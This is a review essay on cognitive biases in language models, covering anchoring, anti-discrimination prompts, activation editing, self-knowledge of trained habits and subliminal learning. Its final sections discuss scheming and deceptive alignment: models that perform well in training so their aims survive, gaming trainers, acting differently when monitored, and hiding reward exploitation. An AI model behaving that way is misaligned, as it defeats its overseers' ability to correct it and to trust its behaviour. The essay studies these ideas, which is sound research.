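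Lou and Sun had more success when they gave GPT-4 both anchoring predictions at once. On eight of the twelve questions, its answer was very close to the one it gave without them. On one, it answered 78 without an anchor, about 75 or 82 with one anchor, and 78 with both. On all eight, the anchors lay on either side of the unanchored answer, so their effects could cancel out. On another question, GPT-4 answered 6 without an anchor, 9 or 11.7 with one, and 10 with both. Anchors that push the answer in the same direction don't cancel out, so whoever chooses them needs a rough idea of the right answer.

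### Synthetic questions and reasoning models

For *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues used an AI model to draft 100 questions, which people then checked and refined. Sixty followed the standard procedure, in which the model being tested is first asked whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor. The other forty began with an irrelevant number, such as the one a slot machine stopped on. The researchers counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and fairly large.

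By this standard, eleven models were anchored on between 22% and 61% of the questions, the smallest models most often. The two anchored least often, Qwen3 at 22% and DeepSeek-R1 at 25%, are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. GPT-4o, which does not, was anchored on 27%. The gap is small and the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that the reasoning itself helped.

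Huang and colleagues tested remedies only on two small models. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model was anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Asked to think carefully about the question | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Given a second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Given helpful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
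| Asked to set a standard first, then rethink | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Asking the models in general terms to be careful did not reduce anchoring in either one. The last remedy helped Llama considerably but did not help Qwen at all. But for the questions with irrelevant numbers, any sizeable change in an answer counted as anchoring, even if the answer didn't move towards the number. Some of the anchoring reported in the table may therefore be a different kind of error.

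### Buyers told about the seller's tactic

The nearest equivalent to an experiment that warns people about a bias is a set of simulated price negotiations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model sell products to another, using 161 products from a collection of online bargaining dialogues. In some negotiations they instructed the seller to open with a price above its target. In others they also told the buyer that the seller was doing this.

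The researchers scored each deal on a scale where 1 means the buyer got its target price and 0 means it paid the most it should accept. The table shows how much the high opening price lowered the buyer's score.

| Buyer | Loss if not told | Loss if told | Share of the loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 24% |
| Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 49% |
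| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 | 100% |

The four ordinary models recovered between a sixth and a half of what they had lost, much like the students whom Wilson and colleagues warned about anchors. The reasoning model o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o when it wasn't told about the tactic, but it recovered much more of the loss when told. QwQ, built from Qwen2.5, recovered everything.

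These figures don't show how much bias the buyers removed from their own judgment. A buyer who learns that the seller has inflated the price also learns that the seller will probably accept less, and can bargain harder without reconsidering what the item is worth. A high opening price can also raise the final price without biasing anyone, if both sides make concessions in steps.

Takenami and colleagues also had the buyers fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. They read fifty pairs of negotiations between GPT-4o models, and in 32 of them the buyer reported being more satisfied after the high opening price, even though it had paid more. The questionnaire answers would therefore have been a poor way to tell whether the tactic had worked.

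### Whether anchoring has shrunk in newer models

Newer models still show anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found it in all seven models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. An anchor moved the average answer by 16% of the length of the answer scale, with individual models ranging from 11% to 20%. The anchoring test had only five questions, and stronger models were available by late 2026.

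Kraishan also found that letting the models reason more before answering didn't reliably reduce anchoring. The highest limit was 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), but GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 on average and Claude about 600. The experiment therefore didn't test whether thousands of tokens of reasoning would help.

An instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). The instruction is similar to pointing out the source of a bias to a person without asking her to correct for it.

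The results depend heavily on whether a model already knows the answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Its anchoring index was 0 on general-knowledge questions. On questions about invented commodities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning the model more or less repeated the anchor. Prior knowledge seems to protect models from anchoring, as it may have protected the students who knew how many countries belonged to the United Nations.

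A model's confidence may matter more than its accuracy in resisting anchors. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman, *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models*, as reporting that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong but remain susceptible when their confidence is low, even if they are accurate.

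Bose points out that repeating the anchor may be reasonable when it is the only information available. Varying the number's source is one way to test this. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable source. A model that uses anchors sensibly should disregard numbers attributed to the generator and follow those attributed to the reliable source.

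Jhang mainly tested whether asking language models for five weighted estimates instead of one would reduce anchoring and several other biases. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking for five estimates did not consistently reduce the biases. Of 45 tests planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect, an increase in error, was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about.

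These studies suggest that large recent models are less easily anchored than small older ones, and may not be anchored at all on questions they can already answer correctly. An anchor can still move a model's answer a long way when the model has to guess. The studies use different questions and measures, so they don't show how much the effect has shrunk.

### When naming an experiment produces its result

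Language models learn from text that describes famous psychology experiments and their results. Telling a model about a bias may therefore cue what it has learned about how people behave in such experiments.

Bose named the anchoring study in some prompts and presented the same task as routine work in others. Naming the study did not reduce anchoring on the invented quantities, where the index went from 0.95 to 1.01. These prompts didn't ask the model to avoid the bias, so Bose tested only whether mentioning it was enough to reduce it.

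In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people judge which of several lines matches another after hearing the rest of the group give the same wrong answer. When Bose presented this to gpt-oss-120B as an ordinary group task, the model never followed the group. When the prompt described it as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct one. With unfamiliar symbols in place of lines, it followed the group 39% of the time.

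Two Llama models hardly changed when the prompt named the experiment, so the effect is not general. Researchers still have a reason to test a model without the warning first. If a warning can itself produce biased answers, researchers who test only warned models will mistake those answers for a bias that the warning failed to remove.

### Instructions not to discriminate

When a bias comes from a model's weights, researchers can't remove its source by editing the prompt, but they can instruct the model not to act on it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, using models of various sizes that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

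In one experiment, the prompt came from a law professor deciding whether to admit a student to a popular class. It gave the student's race, sex, grades and admission test score. The researchers changed only the race and compared how likely the model was to recommend admission.

Without any instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit black students than white students with the same record. The researchers then added a request that race and gender play no part in the decision, and had the model write about how to be fair before it answered. It became 7 points more likely to admit the black students, an overcorrection more than twice as large as the original bias.

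The size of the correction depended on how much feedback training the model had received. With the request alone, the largest model went through the full range of outcomes:

- after 50 steps of training, it was still about 15 points less likely to admit black students;
- after about 600 steps, it treated both groups equally;
- after 1,000 steps, it was about 10 points more likely to admit black students.

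The request was worded the same way throughout. A user who tried it on one version of the model could not have assumed it would work equally well on the next.

Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring black students might be desirable where a decision is meant to make up for past injustice. But the model was asked for recommendations "in no way based on" race, and by that standard it overcorrected. The experiment can't show why, but the model may have treated a request for fairness as a hint to favour a disadvantaged group, as people may treat an instruction to correct for a bias as a hint about the answer the researchers want.

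Instructions worked better where the right answer was easier to identify. In another test, the models received a passage about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi with a phone, and then answered which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage didn't contain the answer, so the correct choice was that nobody could tell. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and the instruction combined with written reasoning reduced it by 84%. A model can answer this question correctly by detecting that information is missing, without estimating how biased it is, but the law professor's question has no "can't tell" option.

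Ganguli and colleagues also specified the result they wanted in numbers, which the warnings given to people had not done. The model had to fill in a pronoun for someone with a particular job, such as a nurse. When the prompt gave the percentages of male and female pronouns to use, the largest model's choices followed the real employment figures almost perfectly. It could hit this stated target without knowing the size of its own bias.

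### Realistic hiring prompts

Later models did well on simple tests of discrimination but not on more realistic ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to decide which applicants to interview for jobs in information technology. They gave each model the same résumés, varying the names and pronouns to suggest that the applicant was black or white, and male or female.

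Every prompt in the main comparisons contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another explicitly told the model neither to favour historically disadvantaged groups nor to discriminate against them.

In the simple version of the test, the interview rates for black and white applicants differed by less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The differences grew to as much as 12 points. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

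Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When given a description of Meta's culture and answering only yes or no, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured black applicants by 6 to 9 points. The gap vanished when the models explained their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to hire very selectively. Removing all language about diversity from the description made little difference.

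The direction of the bias looks like overcorrection, since employers have more often been accused of the reverse. But every prompt in the main comparisons included an instruction against bias, so they can't show what the instructions did. The models might have favoured black and female applicants anyway because of their training, in which case the instructions removed too little of an existing bias. Or the instructions might have created the bias. Testing prompts with the same company details but no instruction would help to settle this.

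The models' explanations gave no sign of the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying that her skills from government work would transfer to a technology company. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, giving as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

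Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, like Ms. Green's belief that Mr. Jones was arrogant. The bias shows only when someone compares the two decisions. Researchers can do this with a model by submitting the same résumé twice.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender from inside the models, so that the models would have nothing to correct for. As a model processes a text, it represents each word, in context, as a long list of numbers called an activation. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that moving an activation in that direction or its opposite makes the text it represents more or less about the concept.

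To find the direction for race, the researchers averaged a model's activations over texts about black people and over texts about white people, then took the difference between the averages. They rescaled this difference so that unusually variable numbers would not dominate it. They then edited every activation while the model read a résumé. If **v** is the activation, **u** is the direction (with length 1) and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups' positions along it, the edited activation is

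**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *m*)**u**.

Suppose texts about black applicants average 2 along this direction and texts about white applicants average 6, so the midpoint is 4. A word at 5.5 moves down to 4, and a word at 2.5 moves up to 4. The rest of each word's activation stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer of the model.

In the four models they edited, this reduced the differences in interview rates to typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, even with the realistic prompts under which the instructions had failed. They found the directions using short invented scenarios rather than résumés, so the method did not depend on seeing the test material.

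The edit also worked when an applicant's college suggested their race but their name did not, a clue that would remain if a human resources department hid only names. Some résumés mentioned an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, and others mentioned one at Georgetown or Emory. The unedited models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed most of that difference.

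The method resembles blind review more than correction. With an instruction, the model still has the information and must avoid using it, while the edit makes the information much harder to use. Jhang, Christian and Mazor (2026) draw a similar distinction in work on discrimination and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Editing lowered the models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma-2, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for two versions of Gemma-3. In the realistic setting, the smaller Gemma-3's average acceptance rate also rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't easily explain an increase this large. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group would increase the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably changed the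 model's decisions about both groups.

The edit requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually give their customers, and Karvonen and Marks tested it only on models that anyone can download. Someone must also decide in advance which attributes to remove. Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender, with two groups for each, and the edit would not necessarily affect a bias about age or disability.

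### Training that may have overshot

Overcorrection might also happen during training. Besides anchoring, Kraishan tested framing, in which people's willingness to take a risk depends on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Framing shifted the models' choices by 34% of the scale, in the opposite direction to people's. Kraishan suggests that training models to give answers that people consider rational may have made them overcorrect.

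Kraishan acknowledges that this is only one possible reading. The framing test had five questions, and other models had earlier shown biases in the usual human direction on the benchmark that the questions came from. Testing the same model before and after the relevant stage of training would show whether the training caused the reversal. Ganguli and colleagues made that kind of comparison for race. Without an instruction to be fair, more feedback training reduced their largest model's bias against black students but never made it favor them. The model favored them only when the prompt also included that instruction.

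### What an instruction supplies

An instruction against bias spares the model some of the steps in correcting for it. The professor who asks for a decision unaffected by race has already suspected a bias, identified its likely source and decided that it is unwanted. The model still has to work out how far to change its answer, and the largest model in that experiment got this wrong.

These experiments therefore can't show whether a model would correct a tendency without being asked. Ganguli and colleagues argue that their models had already learned what discrimination is from their training text, since the prompts never defined it. Yet the largest model still favoured white students until someone asked it not to, so in that experiment having the concept wasn't enough for the model to apply it to its own answers.

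Obeying the request also does not show that the model objected to the bias. The same models matched the real share of women in each occupation when a prompt asked for that, and avoided gendered pronouns when a prompt asked for no stereotyping. Ganguli and colleagues warn that people could use the same technique to make a model's answers more harmful. To find out whether a model corrects itself without being asked, researchers would have to give it a prompt that does not mention bias and see whether it checks its own decisions.

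## Whether a model that knows how it was trained could cancel the effect

People who know that something has influenced their judgment often fail to remove the influence. By analogy, a language model that knows training shaped it may be unable to undo that shaping. This matters for AI safety because some researchers worry that a model could recognise that it is being trained and stop its developers from changing its aims.

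One way to test the analogy is to ask whether a model could meet the four conditions for a successful correction. Suppose Marta asks an AI model to mark her plan for the café, and it gives the plan 8 out of 10. During training, people compared the model's answers and tended to prefer the flattering ones, so it now marks most plans too high. It has also read that this sort of training encourages flattery. To correct Marta's mark, the model would have to be aware that flattery affected it, want to remove that effect, know how many points the flattery added, and be able to subtract them.

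### Awareness of a trained tendency

Models can sometimes describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) took finished models and trained them further on narrow sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Some models learned to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one, and others learned to write insecure code. The models could then describe these habits, although they had not been trained to describe themselves.

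Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with models that anyone can download. They asked the models, for example, whether they preferred risk or safety. The gambling models described themselves correctly every time, and the insecure-code models did so about 85% of the time.

They also found that adding a single fixed direction to a model's activations reproduced nearly all of this effect, which allows a simpler reading of the self-reports. If fine-tuning pushes the idea of risk into whatever the model writes, the model will choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. That answer is accurate, but the model could give it without having noticed anything about its choices. The directions for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, which suggests separate habits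 of description rather than a general ability of models to observe themselves.

Fine-tuning of this kind produces narrow, strong tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied models as companies release them. They ran nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, and asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. They then compared several ways of predicting this behaviour by how well the predictions correlated with it. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means that they were unrelated to it.

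| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
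| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of how they differ from other assistants. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answer more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general, which resembles the bias blind spot in people. Larger models were not reliably better at predicting their own behavior, though the comparison could have missed a small improvement.

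Marta's model could therefore tell her that AI assistants tend to flatter people, which it could have learned from text. It would have much more trouble telling her whether it flatters people more than other assistants do, or is more flattering about cafés than about other businesses.

Training can even give a model a habit while making it worse at naming that habit. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small Llama model to avoid five cooking ingredients, including garlic and butter. It avoided all five in about 90% of dishes, up from 4% before training. Agarwal then told the model that it had been trained to avoid certain common ingredients and asked which ones. The original model, presumably guessing, named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers, while the trained versions did so in only about 19%.

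The trained versions may have avoided writing the words "garlic" and "butter" even in an answer about avoiding them. But when Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would personally use, its answers matched its later behaviour 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. A model may therefore be able to predict what it will do without being able to state the rule it follows.

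Researchers can train models to report their own habits better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of models known habits, then trained a single add-on that gets any of them to describe its own. Models from the Qwen3 family described their habits less than 10% of the time without the add-on, and the largest did so 77% of the time with it.

They also tried the add-on on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automatic scoring system and to hide that it did so. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, up from 2, but it never stated their aim, which was to get a high score. When *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the method on a new set of fine-tuned models, the rate of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero.

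### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model with poor self-knowledge might hope to learn more from a record of its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that traits can pass between models through data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
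2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers that remain.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it becomes more likely to say "cat".

Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

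The student can state its preference, which is how the researchers detect it. But it could read every number in its training data without learning where the preference came from. Ms. Green has a similar problem with her dislike of Mr. Jones. To know how it was trained, a model would have to know both what its training data contained and how the data changed it.

The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found it only when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on repeating the training's opening instructions in the test. In one case, wolves appeared in 50% of a student model's answers with those instructions and in 13% without them, compared with 9% before any fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud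 and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

Other experiments suggest that the problem extends beyond lists of numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits passed from teacher to student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text expressed the opposite of the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's. These experiments show that a harmless-looking training record can't rule out hidden transmission, though they don't show that it shapes the models people use.

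### Whether the model would object

An influence counts as contamination only if the person would object to it. Ms. Green objects to racial bias because of values she held before she met Mr. Jones. A model's weights start out as random numbers, so it has no values from before its training and has to judge that training by values the training gave it.

Marta's model could still object. Training might give it both a habit of flattery and a commitment to honesty, and it could then criticise the flattery as dishonest. People do the same when they are raised with both a prejudice and a principle that condemns it. But if training had taught the model that generous marks are a form of kindness, it would see nothing to correct, like the law partner who thinks it fair to consider race.

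*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, warns that training may leave models with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, "possibly without even being aware of this themselves". Anthropic therefore asks its models not to undermine people's ability to find and correct such errors.

The comparison with contamination fits best when training happens in stages. A model might acquire an aim early on and then face further training that would replace it. Its current aim would give it a reason to object to that training. This situation worries people who write about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect other aims.

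### The missing baseline

To correct by the right amount, a model would need to know what its answer would have been without the influence, called *T* in the earlier arithmetic. If the influence is only the stage of training that encouraged flattery, *T* is the mark the model would have given Marta's plan before that stage. Developers who kept a copy of the earlier version could find *T* by running it on the plan. If the influence is the whole of training, *T* does not exist, because an untrained network would produce gibberish.

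Even where a baseline exists, a model talking to Marta can't normally consult it. It has to rely on its own estimate of how strong its tendencies are, and the evidence on the accuracy of such estimates is mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision. Two models' reports of those weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights.

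The models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves, without observing how they made decisions. An accurate stored fact would be just as useful for correction. The bigger problem is that a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so a model could easily correct by the wrong amount.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tracked self-ratings through two rounds of training. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, which made the models give harmful answers on many other subjects. They then trained the same models on the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the results were:

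| Average score | After wrong answers | After correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the models' answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Models' ratings of their own misalignment | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The models' self-ratings moved in the right direction but fell much further than the harmfulness of their answers. The largest model recovered well, while the two smaller ones rated themselves as much improved but kept giving harmful answers. The size of the gap between 0.43 and 0.14 can't be interpreted precisely, because the two rows measure different things and the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a small model that relied on its self-rating would have stopped correcting too early.

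Training a model to know itself better can also change its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records. But the fine-tuning also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the fine-tuning.

### Three meanings of control

"Cancelling" the effect of training could refer to any of three acts:

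- **Changing the disposition**, so that the model no longer tends to flatter anybody.
- **Overriding it in one output**, so that Marta gets an honest mark, whatever the next user gets.
- **Resisting later training**, so that a future round of training fails to change the model's aims.

A model can't change its disposition by thinking about it, because its weights normally stay fixed while it answers. Even if it fully recognizes its own flattery, that insight is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves the text and uses it in later prompts or training. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) compares prompting with fine-tuning for a model whose financial forecasts overreacted to recent news. Telling the model to act as a rational investor did not correct the bias, and warning it specifically about extrapolating too far only reduced it. After researchers fine-tuned the model on rational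 forecasts, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

Overriding a disposition in one output is more feasible, though models told to correct a bias often correct by the wrong amount. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several such instructions and found that none consistently kept a model's trained biases out of its answers. However, *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compared eight methods of reducing social bias and found that prompts generally worked better than further training, perhaps because models give more weight to the prompt than to what they learned in training.

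These findings are compatible if a prompt can greatly improve an answer without changing the underlying model. The original tendency would then return whenever a user left the prompt out. A model may also be able to keep a concept out of its answer while still processing it internally. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) proposes that telling a model to avoid a concept often preserves the model's internal representation of it and may strengthen that representation, much as people told not to think of a white bear find it hard to avoid doing so.

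Models have some control over their internal states. Li Ji-An, Hua-Dong Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, gave models sentences labelled according to the activations each one produced. The models learned from these examples to report and shift those activations, but only along some of the directions tested. If a tendency lay along one of those directions, a model with this ability might suppress it more thoroughly than it could by choosing its words.

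On resisting later training, Vaugrante and colleagues cite 2024 research in which models strategically behaved as expected when monitored and differently when not.

### Models that measure and retrain other models

A capable model can also read research about models like itself and, if its developers give it access to the weights and enough computing power, run experiments. It could then, without introspecting, have an earlier version mark a thousand business plans, compare those marks with its own, and train a copy of itself until the flattery was gone.

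Most parts of this already work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents retrained other models to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and social bias. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate program, and tried again. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents never saw. These methods outperformed proposals from 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers could not revise theirs.

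In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and the 65% may be slightly too high because the same audit was used to pick the best attempt.

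This is a serious objection to the claim that models can't undo the effects of training, but the agents succeeded as outside observers. People chose the ten faults, decided that they were unwanted and supplied the tests. That solved the problems of awareness and motivation and much of the problem of size, so the agents had to supply the control. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no test to work against when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have built one. An agent retraining a copy of itself would have the same difficulty, and it might also fail to notice the same faults as the copy.

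Retraining can also make a model worse. Vaugrante and colleagues made GPT-4.1 broadly harmful by retraining it on only 800 wrong trivia answers. A model with unsupervised access to its own weights could presumably remove good tendencies as easily as bad ones, so whether a model can cancel its training depends partly on what its developers let it modify.

### Whether an anchor is a fair comparison

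Much of the best evidence that people fail to correct for known influences comes from anchoring, which affects a single estimate. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model over a huge number of examples, and the changes persist across conversations.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a trained belief can spread beyond the setting in which it was trained. Researchers trained models only in a setting where the model played an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, then tested them with an ordinary assistant's instructions or with none. The belief showed up in all 30 combinations of model and setting, at 44% to 88% of its original strength. It also affected unrelated tasks. After being told that an answer was wrong, models with a negative belief were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop than models with the corresponding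 positive belief.

Training is in one respect harder to correct for than an anchor. A student who suspects that a number has misled her can look up the answer in the phone book, and the number won't affect how she reads it. A model that checks its mark for Marta's plan uses the same trained sense of what makes a plan good that produced the mark. Belief perseverance is a closer parallel to training, because students who had explained a false finding went on to judge new cases by it.

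In another respect, a lasting tendency is easier to deal with, because it affects many cases that can be compared. A person who is late every week can work out that she needs to leave twenty minutes earlier, whereas nobody can tell from one estimate how far an anchor moved it. Marta's model, or anyone who kept its marks, could compare them with how the businesses turned out. But this would give only an average error, which might not apply to her café, and the model would need somewhere to store the result.

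The analogy is therefore more useful for showing that knowing about an influence doesn't guarantee control over it than for predicting how much control a model would have.

### What the argument implies for deceptive alignment

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the fullest account of how deceptive alignment might arise. He calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. In the most common version, the model has an aim that reaches beyond its current task. It realises that training will change this aim if it behaves badly, so it behaves well until it is free to pursue it. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human model with coherent goals and an understanding of its situation.

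The story depends on good behaviour protecting the model's aim. In the strictest form of this view, once a model is trying as hard as it can to do what training rewards, further training will improve its skills without changing its aims. Carlsmith doubts this, for a reason that resembles the argument from human correction. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. While the altruist works, a machine adjusts his brain to make good brick-stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist might well end up loving bricks, even though he knows exactly what the machine does and wants to keep his values.

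This thought experiment can't establish what would happen to a model, but it shows that the answer depends on whether a model's aims are separate from its skills. If they are, training could improve the skills without changing the aims. If both consist of the same habits and patterns of attention, training that improves the skills will probably change the aims too. Carlsmith also raises a worry, which he credits to Katja Grace, that a schemer's aims might drift during training, because many different aims would lead it to behave equally well and training wouldn't favor the original one.

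A model could try to protect its aim more directly, by arranging its own thinking so that its performance collapses whenever the aim changes. Training would then select against the change. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman, because it would have to detect tiny changes in its own goals. The evidence on self-reports supports him for current models, which struggle to predict even how often they will give in to a user who disagrees.

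Gaming the training process is much easier. A schemer only has to produce the answers its trainers want, not remove an influence from its own mind. It can work out those answers from what it knows about the trainers, without estimating how biased it is. Ms. Green can similarly write a 7 on the form while still disliking Mr. Jones. People's failures to correct their judgments are therefore weak evidence that a model couldn't deceive its trainers. They are more relevant to whether its aims would survive the years of good behaviour.

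A model's aims may not need to survive training for it to scheme. Carlsmith points out that it might expect later models to have similar aims anyway, or might cooperate with AIs whose aims differ from its own. He finds these possibilities more speculative on the whole, but a model that relied on them could scheme without being able to protect itself from training. Someone who accepts the whole argument from contamination should therefore think scheming somewhat less likely, but not rule it out.

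Carlsmith's critics Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reach a more reassuring conclusion. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they argue against the idea that scheming is likely because many different aims would lead to it. They say the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn to generalize. Of the possible networks that fit a set of addition problems, far more fail on new problems than can add, yet training reliably finds networks that can add.

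They also reject the idea that a model has an inner goal separate from its behaviour. In their view, describing a model's goals is a way of summarising what it does in different situations. If they are right, a model would have no hidden goal to protect while training changed its behaviour, so the question of whether it could cancel the effect would hardly arise. Carlsmith shares some of these doubts but draws the narrower conclusion that a schemer might fail to protect its goal.

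Their essay hasn't settled the matter. Carlsmith told them that he relies on a looser argument, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves weight unless something in training works against it. They think this argument fails for the same reason. Other defenders replied that they never meant to count possible networks in this way. The example of addition shows that counting can mislead, but not which aims training will produce.

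The persistence of training is mixed news for both sides. If a model can't easily undo its training, one that has learned to be honest won't stop being honest just because it finds out that a company trained it to be, but one that has learned to flatter will also keep flattering, even if it has read the research and sincerely objects. If training keeps reshaping a schemer's aims despite its efforts, rewarding honest marks might make it an honest model, while rewarding pleasing ones might replace its secret aim with a lasting wish to please.
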